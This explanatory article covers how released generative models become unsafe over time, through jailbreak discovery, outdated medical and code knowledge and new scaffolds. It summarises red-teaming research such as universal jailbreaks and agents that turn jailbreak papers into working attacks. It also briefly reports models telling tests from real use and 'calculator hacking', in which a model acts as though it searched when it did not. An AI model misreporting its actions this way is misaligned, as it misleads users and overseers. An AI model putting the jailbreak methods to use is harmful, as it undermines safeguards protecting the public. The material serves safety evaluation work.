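# How released generative models become unsafe or unacceptable over time, and how they are monitored and retired

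## How a model can become unsafe without changing

A generative model produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Before releasing one, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually test whether it will help with crimes, mislead users or produce material they forbid. A model can pass those tests and still become unsafe months later, even if nobody has altered it. People find new ways around its protections or connect it to tools it didn't have at launch, and sometimes they begin to object to things it has always done. Providers monitor released models, fix some of these problems, and eventually withdraw each model.

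The model's *weights* stay the same throughout. These are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, conversations with users do not change the weights. A chatbot can recall a user's name or answer from an uploaded file because the surrounding software places that information in its input.

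A *snapshot* is one dated, fixed version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an identifier such as claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same weights, and an updated version gets a new identifier. Some older models also have an alias, a shorter name that points to the latest dated snapshot. Software that calls a model by its alias can therefore get new weights without a change to its code.

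Providers use *safeguards*, which are measures meant to prevent harmful use of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an imaginary developer. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Automatic filters, called classifiers, check users' messages and the model's replies and block some of them. The developer also checks identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and pays people who report a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the filters on newly found jailbreaks. Of the barriers to an attacker, only the trained refusals are in the model's weights.

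### What a test before release measures

A release evaluation is the set of tests that a developer, or an outside body with early access, runs on a model before its public release. Some tests consist of fixed questions with scored answers. Others use a red team, people whose job is to break the model's safeguards. The result is often a rate, such as the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts in a test that produce the targeted harmful output.

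Failure rates on safety tests can be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives several reasons: the tests may cover too few kinds of use, testers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, and models can often tell a test from a real conversation. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use.

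They instead took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after launch. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the live system, and only a little to changes in what users asked. Rates also changed while a single model was in service, and for the median category they varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI edited its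 system prompts (standing instructions that precede each conversation) in those same months, so changes in use may not be the only cause.

Small features of the test also affect measured safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice safety questions. Measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the question sets, rising on some and falling on others. Gringras attributes this to the measurement, since the two formats need different scoring, and not to any difference in the models. One software wrapper, which splits a task into pieces and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, but the effect varied widely. On questions about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points with this wrapper, while Llama 4 gained 18.8.

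A change in the date alone can alter a model's answers. Many models receive the current date in a hidden preamble, and in *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed that date while holding everything else fixed. Across six fairly small models, a median 6.6% of test questions flipped between right and wrong from one plausible date to another. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3%. The flips mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy shifted by only about two points, but a single answer can matter for safety. On Llama-3.2-3B, changing the date caused 15 to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks to fail.

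A release evaluation measures a model in one configuration, with the questions, software and attacks the testers had at the time. Applying the result to another setting needs a separate argument. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) extends this point to products built on a tested model, where the model's tendencies may carry over even if the measured rate and the safety verdict based on it do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, calls the wider problem the "evaluation gap". It uses the term mainly for capabilities, because systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions.

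### Acceptable at a given time

Engineers of other products have long treated safety as relative to a time and a society. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society". Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, which depends partly on how many people are exposed to the hazard. The guide also warns, in terms that suit AI well, that "safe" means protected from *recognised* hazards and that nobody can test for the others.

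For a model with fixed weights this gives a simple rule. The model is acceptable at time *t* if the harm expected from it, given the attacks known and the uses made of it at *t*, is at most the limit accepted at *t*. In symbols:

N(t) × p(t) × D(t) ≤ L(t)

Here N is the number of harmful attempts a day, p is the share that succeed, D is the average damage from a success, and L is the limit. The value of p depends on the weights, the safeguards, and what attackers have learned by time *t*. For unintended harm, such as bad medical advice, N is the number of ordinary uses a day and p is the share that go wrong.

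To illustrate the rule, suppose a model faces 1,000 harmful attempts a day, 0.1% of them succeed, each success counts as one unit of harm, and the accepted limit is 5 units a day.

| Situation | Attempts a day | Share that succeed | Harms a day | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 5 | passes |
| A new attack spreads | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 5 | fails |
| Attempts multiply | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 | fails |
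| The limit falls to zero | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | fails |

The weights are the same in every row. Smaller changes can also combine to push the model over the limit. If attempts triple and the success rate doubles, the model causes 6 harms a day and exceeds the limit, though neither change alone would have been enough.

A change in norms can also change what counts as a harm. Suppose the same model holds 30 romantic conversations a day with teenagers, and nobody has been counting them. Once people decide that these are harmful, the daily total of harms rises from 1 to 31, with no new attack and no new users. Written standards in this area do change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an 18 August 2026 revision of the company's specification for model behaviour that, among other things, clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

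Clymer and colleagues work out the misuse side of the rule in more detail. They multiply the expected number of serious attempts by the damage from a success and by the chance of success, averaged over the amounts of time that different people are willing to spend. They then subtract the risk that would exist without AI assistance, so that only the model's own contribution counts against the threshold. They model safeguards as a delay. If an attacker needs *r* answers and an unprotected model would supply *Q* a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards lengthen this to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting round them, and many people give up before then.

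A good new jailbreak shrinks E(r) towards zero, so the same people can get much further with the same effort. Clymer and colleagues expect such jailbreaks to be more likely to appear after release, because far more people are then searching for them. Defences also become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that detectors trained at one time did poorly against later jailbreaks. The harm may not follow immediately, however. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, three months passed between the appearance of a jailbreak that worked on everything and risk crossing the threshold. That figure comes from example parameters in what they call a toy model, and it would be much shorter for a kind of harm that takes an attacker only days.

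The weak point of the rule is the limit, L, which some industries do set as a number. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, and a British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year for the risk of death. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require stronger protections once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds can miss the changes described here, because a tenfold rise in attempts does not change the model's capabilities. Some developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that of earlier or rival models. Ziosi and colleagues note that if every model is a little riskier than the last, total risk can climb without anyone detecting it. The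 inequality therefore helps separate the causes, but few people could fill it in with real figures.

### Unsafe, unacceptable, outdated, superseded

A model has become *unsafe* when its expected harm has risen above the limit, as with the new attack or the flood of attempts in the example. *Unacceptable* covers any failure of the inequality, including when the limit has dropped and the model does no more harm than before. Both would count as unsafe under the ISO/IEC definition, which includes tolerability in safety. The distinction is still useful because the two call for different evidence. To show that a model has become unsafe, someone has to find the attack or count the harms, but if a legislature has banned something the model does, reading the law may be enough to show that it is unacceptable.

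A model is *outdated* when its knowledge has fallen behind. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. This date can be imprecise. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on data up to July 2025 but describes its knowledge as most reliable only through January 2025. An outdated model is harmless if it is only missing a recent football result, but it can be unsafe if it is missing a recent drug warning.

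A *superseded* model has been replaced by a newer product. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove several older image models on 1 December and recommended gpt-image-2 instead, according to its *Deprecations* page. The entry mentions no hazard. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers liability for defective products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, the arrival of a better product does not by itself make the older one defective. However, ISO/IEC call for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes further improvements affordable, so a risk that people tolerated when every model carried it may seem careless once most models do not.

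### Frozen models and changing ones

Sometimes a model seems to have changed because the provider has changed it. The provider may have retrained it, producing a new snapshot that needs its own evaluation, or may have kept the weights and changed the system around them. Anthropic says that the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) can change while the model's identifier stays the same, and that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Users can rarely tell from the outside which of these changes has happened.

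A model could also learn while in use, adjusting its weights according to what users accept or reject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant whose users often push back when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, and the assistant gradually learns to refuse less without anyone attacking it. Leading models did not yet learn this way at scale when the Initiative published the example in January 2026. A frozen model stays the same between updates, but its evaluation result can still stop being valid. The invented model above was never updated, and each of three outside changes was enough to turn its pass into a fail. The Initiative's view that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update is therefore too generous.

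### Hosted and open-weight models

The options for dealing with a failing model depend on where it runs. A *hosted model* runs on the computers of its provider or a cloud partner, so the provider can change it or end access to it. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, copy and run. Nearly all the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe rely on the model being hosted. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and has no account that the provider could suspend, and the publisher cannot patch that copy. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said these models were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

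Under the European directive, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability on the grounds that a defect arose after sale if the cause was a missing safety update within its control. It is not yet clear how courts will apply this rule to weights that anyone can copy.

The provider of a hosted model can lower N in the inequality by banning accounts and lower p by fixing a filter. If both fail, it can switch the model off. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up most of that control at release. It can post a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. D can still be changed, mostly by other people. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure so that a successful attack does less damage.

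## New weaknesses found after release

If a model's weights and safeguards haven't changed since release, a newly discovered jailbreak would have worked on release day too. The set of inputs that can get past the safeguards stays the same, and people find more of those inputs over time.

A developer's testers have limited time before launch. Afterwards, anyone with access can look for weaknesses for as long as the model is available, and can build on what others have found. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online communities. Combining them gave more than 100 million possible attacks. Many of the techniques are optional additions to an attack, so one new technique can roughly double the number of combinations.

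Once an attack is published, other people can now easily use it. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak and write working code for it, in 28 minutes on average. They rebuilt 30 attacks from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025 and ran them all on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the models. However, one attack that succeeded every time on one model never succeeded on another.

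An organised search by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. People also discover faults in training data after a model's release, and these faults can matter even after the provider withdraws the model.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

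p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. A model with a failure rate above that would pass all 3,000 less than one time in twenty. Medical researchers use the same shortcut, the "rule of three", for complications that have not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

Even a low failure rate means many failures if there are enough attempts. For a million attempts like those in the test, the bounds are as follows.

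| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 520 trials in the table match the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 trials are enough to test for a failure rate of 1%, so AdvBench is large enough for common failures, but it is much less useful for rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts is 77% as likely to pass all 520 trials as a model that fails once in 2,000, so a pass barely helps to tell them apart. A larger test helps, but it has the same problem at lower failure rates. After 100,000 trials without a failure, the odds that a model has a given failure rate rather than half that rate fall by less than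 half if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests are weaker evidence than 3,000 different requests. Kaur adds that a model has to be robust to more than the particular inputs in the test, since it may have learned little beyond how to pass that test. A new jailbreak is often a kind of input that the testers did not include, so the 0.1% bound does not cover it, even if the bound remains correct for the inputs they tested.

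A failure rate also depends on how testers try to produce the failure. Timm and colleagues looked for *universal jailbreaks*, defined as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5, and 63 (6%) were universal. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 (77%) were. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 2% with random combinations and 46% with those chosen by experts.

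An attacker who finds one combination that works can also reuse it and share it with others. If, for illustration, one in a million of the 100 million combinations defeated a certain model, there would be 100 working attacks, but a test of 3,000 random combinations would miss all of them 99.7% of the time.

Testers can learn more from each attempt if they adapt to the model's replies. In Kaur's example, a campaign would break a weak model 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the model is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passed questions on a fixed test for failures that occur once in 1,000 attempts. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why testers can learn more from a few days with a skilled red team than from a very long list of questions.

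### How long a weakness can stay hidden

A simple model of discovery, offered only as an illustration, helps explain why a weakness can survive skilled testing and then come to light after release. Suppose an expert needs 7 hours on average to find a certain weakness, and the chance of finding it in the next hour is always the same. The probability of still having missed it after t hours is then

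P(missed) = e^(−t/7)

The probability of missing the weakness is e^−1, or 37%, after seven hours of testing and e^−10, or 0.005%, after seventy hours. A thorough team would almost certainly find this weakness before launch.

Testing before release is likely to miss weaknesses that are harder to find. If a weakness takes 7,000 hours to find on average, 70 hours of testing has a 1% chance of finding it. After release, 1,000 people who are no more skilled than the testers and search for 7 hours each have a 63% chance of finding it, because together they search for 7,000 hours.

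For a model with several weaknesses, the expected number that people have found after H hours of searching in total is

K(H) = Σ (1 − e^(−H/τᵢ))

where τᵢ is the average time needed to find weakness i. The total hours can only go up, so K can only go up as well. This is the sense in which known weaknesses accumulate, although some of them may no longer work if the provider has made repairs.

The formula assumes that the weakness exists, that every hour of searching is equally useful, and that people do not duplicate one another's work. Searchers often try the same published tricks, so 1,000 people may amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent searches. But they also learn from partial successes, and software can do some of the searching. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

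The average search time is also unknown in practice. Suppose a weakness is equally likely to be one that takes an average of 7 hours to find or one that takes 700. Seventy hours of testing would then miss it 45% of the time, compared with 0.005% if it were known to be the 7-hour kind. Testers who found nothing could rule out a 7-hour weakness but would have learned very little about a 700-hour one.

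A model's safeguards can also be stronger against some kinds of misuse than others, so one average cannot describe the whole model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reported that breaking a model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

### What the UK institute found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems, gives some real search times for jailbreaks. The institute's experts posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests to a given model, for every system whose safeguards they tested. The forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

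AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. For the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The newer model required a new attack that took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times the effort. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not reflect the real risk, because the answers could be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

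This comparison of two products does not measure how either changed over time. However, the 10-minute result illustrates the value of earlier discoveries, as the expert was quick because someone else had already found the weakness.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

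AISI's later tests again found universal jailbreaks. In spring 2026, its researchers spent six hours developing one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety documentation. Penligent says that OpenAI blocked those attacks and that AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

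Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak with either random or expert-chosen attacks. Claude Fable 5 had the same result. Their organisation, the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. It added that this was "not a certificate of safety".

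AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 is a good reason to take that warning seriously. The two results are consistent because, before release, OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported. But Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often more powerful, so their result doesn't show what a team with other methods could do.

### Old attacks, new attacks and ageing

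The most direct way to measure how a model's safety changes over time would be to test the same weights and safeguards every year with the attacks known at the time. Most comparisons instead test models of different ages in a single study. For example, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series, using 60 harmful questions and 11 jailbreak methods. It presents the success rates in a grid, with models ordered by release date and attacks by publication date.

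An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original question, which excludes replies that sound willing but contain nothing useful. The scoring method can make a large difference. On 330 answers labelled by people, eight existing methods were right between 29% and 81% of the time, while the automated judge that Huang and colleagues used for the grid was right 95% of the time.

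In the grid, the attacks generally succeed less often against newer models. The trend is clearest within a single model family, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to better safety training. Their design may exaggerate the improvement. They created the attacks using Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini and reused them on the other models, whereas a real attacker could tailor an attack to each target. The attacks also date from 2023 and 2024, so developers of later models had time to prepare for them. Some success rates are low because small models often fail to follow a complicated jailbreak and give a useless answer, not because of safeguards.

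The grid also shows how earlier and later attacks performed against the same old model. If the later attacks succeeded more often, a test at release would have understated how vulnerable the model would prove to be. Huang and colleagues describe no such trend, and even if there were one, the later attacks might be better designed for that particular model. JailMeter is therefore evidence that successor models are better, but it does not show that individual models become more vulnerable over time.

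The tests by Fang and colleagues come closer to showing ageing, because their attacks span more than two years and some are newer than the models. They used a different judge from JailMeter, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Each of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI first released in March 2023, and the average success rate was 78.8%. But attacks from 2023 also worked on it, so the model seems to have been weak from the start, with newer attacks adding more ways to exploit it.

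OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Half of the attacks tested on it never worked, and the average success rate was only 9%. But an attack from a paper published that October succeeded 51% of the time, and testers could not have found it in the literature when the model was released. The newest attacks were not always the most dangerous. Another attack from October never worked, while one from February 2025 succeeded 82% of the time, so a release test that included the February attack would have found a serious weakness.

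The choice of attacks mattered even more for GPT-5.1. Two attacks from 2023 never worked on it, while two from October 2025 succeeded at least 90% of the time. A tester who used only the older pair would have reported no successful attacks. A test suite that once worked well can become outdated because developers learn to block the attacks in it and people find new ones.

Newer models often resist attacks better. *SoK* (2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo failed more than 90% of the time under attacks that adapt to the target, and that some recent models were much more robust. But some older models are safer than newer ones. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe answers under attack 86.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the later Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

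### Attacks that stop working

Attacks can also stop working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. If they do so quickly, the list of known weaknesses will keep growing, but few of them will work at any one time.

The speed of repair can matter as much as the speed of discovery. For example, if people find four weaknesses a month and the provider takes half a month on average to repair each one, about two will be unrepaired at any time (4 × 0.5). If the provider repaired nothing, 48 would be unrepaired after a year.

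Providers can repair only the weaknesses they know about, and only in hosted models they still maintain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report the weaknesses they find. Repairs can also be too narrow. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they adapted the published methods instead of copying the wording. Hundreds of the resulting attacks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

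Hosting a model does not guarantee that the provider will repair it. OpenAI ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on its own computers and could have added filters without changing the weights, but attacks from 2023 still succeeded at least half the time when Fang and colleagues tried them about two years later. Providers may put less work into an old model they expect to retire soon, even if customers still use it.

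The objection mostly fails for open-weight models, since the publisher cannot patch downloaded copies. The October 2025 attack would still work on existing copies of GPT-OSS-120B unless the people running them added their own protections. AISI adds that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

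## Outdated knowledge, new tools and new uses

A model can also become unsafe without anyone attacking it. A correct answer can become wrong when the facts change, new software can let the model do more than it could when testers examined it, and people can start using it for purposes the testers never considered. In the rule N × p × D ≤ L, outdated knowledge mostly raises p, the share of ordinary uses that go wrong. New tools and new uses can raise N, p or D.

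### Facts that change after training

Suppose a model learned in training that a drug is a standard treatment, and a regulator later withdraws the drug because it damages the heart. Without a source of newer information, the model will probably keep recommending it as fluently as before. A release test would have scored that recommendation as correct because the drug was still a standard treatment then.

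*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how outdated cancer guidelines can lead a model to give harmful advice. A model that applies old staging rules, which classify a cancer by how far it has spread, can assign a patient the wrong stage, and the treatment plan is then based on that mistake. It can also recommend a treatment that current guidelines have dropped. Doctors may find it harder to notice that the advice is outdated if the model cites evidence that was valid under the earlier standards.

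*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used medical reviews to build a set of 16,501 questions and answers. The answers to 512 of the questions had changed over time, and all eight models tested had memorised some outdated answers. An average score on medical questions is a poor way to detect this problem, because a model could get all 512 wrong and lose only about 3 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests, by contrast, that newer medical guidance largely displaces older guidance during training. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on what medical guidelines had recommended in earlier years. Their accuracy on the old guidelines was only 25 to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones, though some of the gap may come from models overlooking the year in the question. This is reassuring about a newly trained model, but it doesn't help a model already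 in use when doctors revise a guideline after its knowledge cutoff.

### Outdated code

Programmers build software from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. When a library's maintainers mark a function as deprecated, they are telling people to stop using it, and they may later remove it. Models often recommend deprecated functions anyway because their training data mix code from many periods, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that 37.4% of the library functions GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated. That model is now very old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

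A deprecated function often produces a warning or stops working, which alerts the programmer, but a library version with a security flaw can install and run normally. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chose version 41.0.3 of a cryptography library. The code worked, but that version has seven publicly known flaws.

Wang and colleagues measured how common this is by giving ten models 1,000 tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They asked each model to write code and state a version for every outside library, then looked up those versions in a database of known flaws. Depending on the model, the answers to 36.7 to 55.7% of the tasks included at least one flawed version. Most of the flawed versions were rated high or critical in severity.

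These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary programming. The researchers only used libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and a flaw in a library may not affect the particular code that uses it. When a model stated no version, they also assumed the latest release and counted its flaws. This assumption clearly affected a second test, in which models listed the libraries in a separate file. GPT-5.4 stated a version for only 6% of them, but 28% of its tasks still counted as exposed. In the main test, it stated a version for 95%, and exposure was 46%. The model's choice of versions therefore seems to add risk, but doesn't account for the full 46%.

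Most of the flaws in the software versions that models recommended were public before the model's knowledge cutoff (72 to 91%, depending on the model), so the cutoff does not explain most of the problem. The typical version a model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the cutoff, probably because older releases appear in far more documentation and code than recent ones. Training a new model on more recent data may therefore not be enough. The other 9 to 28% became public after the cutoff, and for a model with fixed weights this share will tend to grow as people keep finding flaws in the versions it recommends.

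Telling the models to avoid library versions with known flaws barely helped. The share of exposed tasks fell from 46.2 to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 50.5 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Supplying a list of safer versions worked much better, lowering the share to between 10.9 and 27.6% across the ten models. Some risk remained because a few libraries had no version without known flaws and the models added libraries that weren't on the list.

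### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Knowledge can become outdated overnight, as it did when two critical flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed on 21 October 2026. More than 70% of websites use PHP, according to estimates cited by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. According to the security advisory from PHP (2026), one flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while setting up a request, and may then treat half-finished data as valid. The other lets data from one request survive into the next. PHP's maintainers fixed both flaws in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35.

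The flaws are real, but the following example is hypothetical. Suppose that in late October a shop owner asks a model to write the configuration for a new web server. The knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, so neither model's training data covers the fixes. If the model specifies an exact 8.4 release from its training data, that release will be older than 8.4.27 and the server will be open to attack. If it specifies only "8.4" and the installer fetches the newest release in that series, the server will still get the fixes.

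One of the flaws first came up in a 2024 security audit, so it could conceivably appear in some training data. But the maintainers took no action at the time, partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. According to Greig, they made it their top priority only after a researcher's report on 11 August 2026. Even if a model had been trained on everything public in June, its training data would have given no reason to treat the flaw as an emergency.

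Switching to a newer model may not help either. Anthropic also lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, after the fixes. Older models also stay in service for a long time. Anthropic says on its *Claude Fable 5.1* page that it will retire that model no sooner than 1 September 2027, when the model's knowledge will be about 14 months old.

Web search can correct much of this, since a model that finds the advisory can recommend a fixed version. But someone has to turn search on, and the model has to use it. Anthropic says Claude determines when to search based on the prompt. A question about whether PHP 8.4 is safe would probably lead to a search, while a request to write a configuration file might not. The file could then contain an old version number with no sign that the model hadn't checked it.

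A model can also have the right information and fail to use it properly. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models wrote code involving 270 changes to Python libraries. When given only a short description of each change, the models took it into account about 75% of the time, and 42.55% of that code ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. Asking the models to reason about the documentation and check their own work improved the results further. The models included GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, which are far behind current ones, so such failures are probably less common now.

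The correct advice on PHP also kept changing after 21 October. PHP later rebuilt its Windows packages to fix a flaw in a bundled component but kept the same PHP version number, so checking that number alone wouldn't show whether a package had the fix. Administrators often limit how much memory a PHP script can use as a precaution, but the advisory told people who couldn't update immediately to remove that limit, because reaching it could trigger the first flaw. A model that relied on its training might well have recommended setting a limit.

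Search cannot find a warning before anyone publishes it. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Search also doesn't fix code that a model wrote months ago. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

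That estimate also shows that people run outdated software without help from AI. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that one analysis identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 showed versions that the project no longer updates. Judging the model's contribution in the shop example would require knowing which version the owner would have installed without it.

### Better tools with the same weights

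Adding web search to a model changes the system that testers evaluated before release. Search gives the model current facts, but it also feeds in text from strangers, which may include instructions meant to mislead it. Search is often one part of a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, breaks up tasks and returns the results of each step. A better scaffold can let an unchanged model complete tasks it previously failed.

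AISI tested this on hacking tasks. Its researchers spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, including the standing instructions, the tools and the way the agent handled long tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points over their previous best scaffold. AISI's staff are experienced testers, so less experienced ones could underestimate a model by more.

The improved scaffold was also cheaper to run. To reach a 25% success rate, it needed only about 13% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a scaffold that the researchers hadn't optimised. An attacker could therefore make seven attempts for the former price of one. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the seven worked would be

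1 − 0.75^7 ≈ 87%

This calculation is too pessimistic for most real tasks, because the 25% is an average and a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again. But it shows why a fall in cost matters even if the success rate per attempt stays the same.

Scaffolds have made a large difference in ordinary programming too. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, AISI compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation. The gap had narrowed in AISI's most recent tests, possibly because the benchmark had become too easy or because developers hadn't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

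More recently, Wang and colleagues gave their models a list of safer library versions and ran the resulting code through a separate set of programming tests.

| Model | Tests passed without the list | Tests passed with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 46.7% |

The weights were the same in both columns. Most of the early failures happened because the library versions would not install, so the list removed an obstacle without improving the models' programming ability. GPT-5.4 had few installation problems to begin with and gained nothing. A tester who saw only the first column would have badly underestimated three of the four models.

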